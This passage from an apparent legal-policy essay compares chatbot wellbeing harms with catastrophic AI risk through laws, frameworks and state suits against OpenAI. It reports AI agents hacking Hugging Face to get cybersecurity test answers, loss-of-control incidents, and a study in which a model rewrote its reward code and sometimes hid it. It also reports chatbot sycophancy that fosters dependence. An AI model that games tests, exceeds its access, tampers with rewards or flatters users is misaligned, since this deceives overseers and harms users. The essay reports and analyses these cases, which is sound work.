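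New York's companion chatbot law has been in force since November 2025. It requires operators to have a crisis protocol and to tell users, at the start of a conversation and every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human. Unlike California's reminders, these notices go to adults too. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so a New York family would have to rely on an ordinary injury claim. Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026 that let injured users sue.

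The European Union's AI Act prohibits a kind of harm instead of listing required notices. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age or disability with the same result. The Act's preamble includes harm that accumulates over time, as it could over months of conversation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

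If the boy lived in Paris, a regulator would probably find the rule on vulnerability easier to apply than the rule on manipulation, because the company may not have intended the chatbot to manipulate him. The regulator would still have to show that the system exploited his age, and a chatbot that flatters adults and children alike arguably doesn't. The ban covers more kinds of conduct than California's rules but is harder to apply to an individual case, because an official can quickly check whether a company has published the protocol California requires.

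### Whether obeying a statute protects a company

Obeying a safety statute usually doesn't rule out liability for negligence. American courts generally treat such a statute as a minimum, so compliance is some evidence of reasonable care, which a jury may reject. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent.

A chatbot company's best California precedent is *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993). A mother who read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin with an English label that warned of a rare disease. The baby developed the disease and was left severely disabled. The state's supreme court held that the manufacturer had no duty to warn in Spanish, because regulators had considered which languages to require and had required only English. A chatbot company could similarly argue that legislators considered how often to remind users to take a break and chose every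 three hours, so a jury shouldn't require a reminder every hour.

But both SB 243 and Adam's Law provide that a company must still meet all its duties under other laws, so a judge would have trouble reading either one as a complete list of what a careful company must do. The statutes also don't address much of what plaintiffs complain about, such as how to train a model.

If a company violates the statute, however, that can help a plaintiff considerably, because a court may presume negligence from the violation of a safety law. Compliance also creates evidence that a family's lawyers could request in discovery. Adam's Law requires companies to document their risk assessments and, in serious cases, to keep a child's conversations about self-harm for at least three years.

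Taking its duties seriously would still help a company in court, because a jury is less likely to award punitive damages against one that assessed the risks, acted on what it found and passed an honest audit.

### Whether federal law may override state rules

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also stop states from regulating a subject at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a measure from a budget bill that was meant to prevent states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking his advisers to propose a national law to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. This one exempted child safety laws from the proposed override, so much of SB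 243 and Adam's Law might survive even if Congress passed it. Congress does not appear to have passed a general override by early December 2026.

The effect of a federal override on the families' lawsuits would depend on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a man sued over a burst heart catheter and lost. A federal statute barred states from imposing their own "requirements" on such devices, and the US Supreme Court held that these included the duties enforced in injury suits. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a woman sue over a drug that had caused her to lose an arm, although federal regulators had approved its label, because Congress had not barred such claims. A law that overrode only state AI statutes would therefore leave negligence claims alone, but one that overrode every state "requirement" for AI systems could end many of them.

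Congress could also strengthen the claims by passing the proposed AI LEAD Act, which would let people of any age sue the developer of an AI product that harmed them. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, supports the bill. It would help adults, who are most of the plaintiffs in the November 2025 suits but get little from laws like Adam's.

### Why scattered deaths are not a catastrophe in law

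California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example of a law focused on catastrophic risk. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain safety incidents to the state. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

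The boy's case is one serious injury, and a thousand similar cases would still be separate incidents. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its American users by 5%, the rough calculation given earlier implies about 470 extra deaths a year. That is more than nine times the number in SB 53, but the deaths would not result from a single incident.

The definition also requires that the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Encouraging suicide is a separate crime in California and isn't on this list. If one faulty update led to 60 suicides in 60 towns, the case would therefore have trouble meeting the definition even if a lawyer established that the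 update was a single incident.

Drawing the line there is defensible, because SB 53 is meant for disasters that nobody could compensate afterwards, while ordinary injury law already deals with one victim at a time. But the penalties don't reflect that difference in scale. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Adam's Law allows $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, so the penalty reaches $1 million when 200 children are affected.

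The threshold also affects which employees are protected when they speak up. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 itself. An employee who studies how a chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers would probably meet neither condition.

California's general whistleblower law covers some of what SB 53 leaves out. It protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or to a manager. An employee who believes that her company has no real crisis protocol can report that as a breach of SB 243, so wellbeing staff have some protection that they lacked before 2026. The general law doesn't normally protect employees who talk to a newspaper, and it offers little to those worried about a harmful practice that no statute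 forbids, such as a chatbot flattering depressed adults.

### What the companies' own frameworks track

The large developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, tracked cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. GPT-4o scored "medium" on persuasion and "low" on the other three. In the persuasion test, OpenAI compared how political articles by GPT-4o and by people affected readers' opinions. The model's articles changed opinions more in three of 12 comparisons.

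OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework on 15 April 2025 and said it would handle it through its usage rules and its instructions for how models should behave. Ten days later it finished releasing the flattering update of GPT-4o. The old persuasion test probably wouldn't have prevented the release, because it measured whether a model could change a stranger's political views, whereas the update mostly strengthened what users already believed.

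The new framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold is far higher than the one in SB 53.

In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm. They are separate from the framework for severe harm. This arrangement could work well if a bad score can delay a launch, as OpenAI had promised for problems with a model's behaviour, but the company hasn't published a threshold at which it must delay one.

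Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, also includes it. Both definitions focus on large effects, though.

| Document | Harm it is mainly about | Treatment of one user's suicide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Outside the framework, though OpenAI tests for suicide separately |
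| Google DeepMind framework, September 2025 | For manipulation, severe harm from changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Outside, unless it belongs to a much larger pattern |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | For manipulation, distorting the behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | The company must report a death to which its model led |
| SB 53, January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Outside the definition |

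SB 53 also requires companies to report some single deaths, such as one that results from a loss of control over a model, but only the EU code clearly covers a user's suicide. Under the code, a company must send a first report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death, or within 15 days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. The code therefore applies a catastrophic threshold to what companies test beforehand and a much lower one to what they report afterwards. This is sensible, because a regulator who received reports of 60 suicides in 60 towns could notice the pattern. But the reporting depends on companies admitting that their model played a part, which they have disputed in nearly every lawsuit.

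### The argument over priorities

People who worry most about catastrophe argue that wellbeing harm distracts from much larger dangers. One of their arguments is that a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an event that kills 100 million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year, about 21 times the 470 in the rough calculation for suicide. They can add that society already has ways to correct smaller harms, since families sue, newspapers investigate and companies change their products, as Character.AI did after Megan Garcia's suit. But nobody could sue after an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI.

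Nobody can measure the one in 10,000 chance, which weakens the arithmetic. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected number is 100 deaths a year, fewer than the 470. The 470 is uncertain too, because nobody has shown that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate at all. A manager also has to decide what an extra month of an engineer's time would achieve, and that month may be better spent on the smaller problem if it is easier to fix. For example, a company can build an automatic check on long conversations now.

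The opposite complaint is that talk of catastrophe distracts from people whom AI is already hurting. In 2023, before the chatbot suits, the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender criticised an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, saying it dwelt on hypothetical dangers. In a related argument, the Center for Humane Technology says that the isolation, delusions and suicide in the November 2025 cases all stem from design choices that maximise engagement, and that OpenAI put its race for dominance ahead of known risks. OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o gives the complaint some support, because it covered help with weapons but missed a fault that millions of people soon noticed.

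There is little evidence that concern about catastrophic risk reduces concern about wellbeing harm, or the reverse. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risk from AI became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public opinion after a short text, and company budgets may work differently. But at OpenAI, the team testing GPT-4o for catastrophic risks had only about a week, and the team working on controlling future systems struggled to get computing power. The release schedule, rather than competition between the two kinds of safety work, apparently limited both. California's lawmakers were also able to address both concerns, and the governor signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk,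 and SB 243, on companion chatbots, within about two weeks of each other.

A third view is that the two dangers partly share a cause, because companies train models to score well on a measure that only approximates what people want. A chatbot rewarded for pleasing users learns to flatter them, and an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat. A July 2026 incident fits this pattern, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face found that the agents were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

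In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to flatter users can lead a model to more serious misbehavior. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, starting with flattering a user's political views and moving on to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a new task in which it could rewrite the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also tried to hide what it had done. A model without this training never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts.

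The experiment is good evidence that flattery and more dangerous cheating can be part of the same learned habit. But the tampering was rare, the setting was artificial, and the model had been trained on several kinds of cheating besides flattery. Training it not to flatter reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

The shared cause also explains only part of wellbeing harm and part of catastrophic risk. How a company trains its model has nothing to do with missing age checks, or with a terrorist getting help from a perfectly obedient model. Making a chatbot less sycophantic would not have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet. The idea of a shared cause is most useful to a company deciding what to research, because better ways of rewarding honest work could reduce both dangers. The company still needs crisis protocols for its users and secure test environments for its agents.

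### Lawsuits that combine the framings

State governments have begun to raise wellbeing harm and catastrophic risk in the same complaint. Iowa's suit against OpenAI, one of eight that states filed in October 2026, is mostly about ChatGPT's effects on children, but Bernard and Hendrix note a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Sam Altman had said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, replied, "we refuse to accept that" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

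Bird had taken up that subject in August, when she led 15 states in demanding answers about the Hugging Face attack. The coalition presents the attack as OpenAI's failure to ensure that its products were safe, according to the Iowa Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Arizona's suit alleges deception on both subjects. One count alleges that OpenAI hid from consumers that its insecure test environments had led to hacking by AI agents, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*. Another concerns the hidden use of sycophancy and human-like traits to make users dependent.

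Consumer protection law makes this possible because it has no threshold like the one in SB 53. If a company falsely tells customers that it tests its models safely, the state can sue whether the danger was to one child or to the power grid. The connection to consumers' choices is weaker for Iowa's count on agents than for its claims about children, since a parent choosing a chatbot for homework may not care how the company isolates its experiments.

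The same court order may not reduce both catastrophic risk and harm to users' wellbeing. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the states want court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI meets specific safeguards. He also cites a Reuters report that Florida, in its suit over harm to children, asked a court to bar the company from developing new models. A halt could make an accident with AI agents less likely. But it could also keep users on older models for longer, and OpenAI's newer models have mostly handled delusional conversations better than GPT-4o did. To protect children, a judge would do better to order specific changes to ChatGPT.

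California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 only over the agents. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

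*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The attack exposed five customer datasets, and no deaths have been reported. It therefore falls far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, though people who fear catastrophe regard such events as warnings. Bonta relies on two older and more general grounds: the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a whole community shares.

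The penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, so the money matters less than the court order Bonta wants, which would require OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger.

Public nuisance may be the more useful ground for both kinds of harm. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for the lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The local governments that sued did not have to prove which company's paint had poisoned which child. Arkansas already includes a public nuisance claim in its suit over ChatGPT, according to Zweifel-Keegan. If judges accept the theory, a state could seek a remedy for many scattered injuries without tracing each one to a particular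 conversation, and for a disaster that hasn't happened yet. But they may well reject it, because lead paint was a physical hazard in identifiable houses, whereas Bonta has to persuade a court that the way a company tests software endangers the public.
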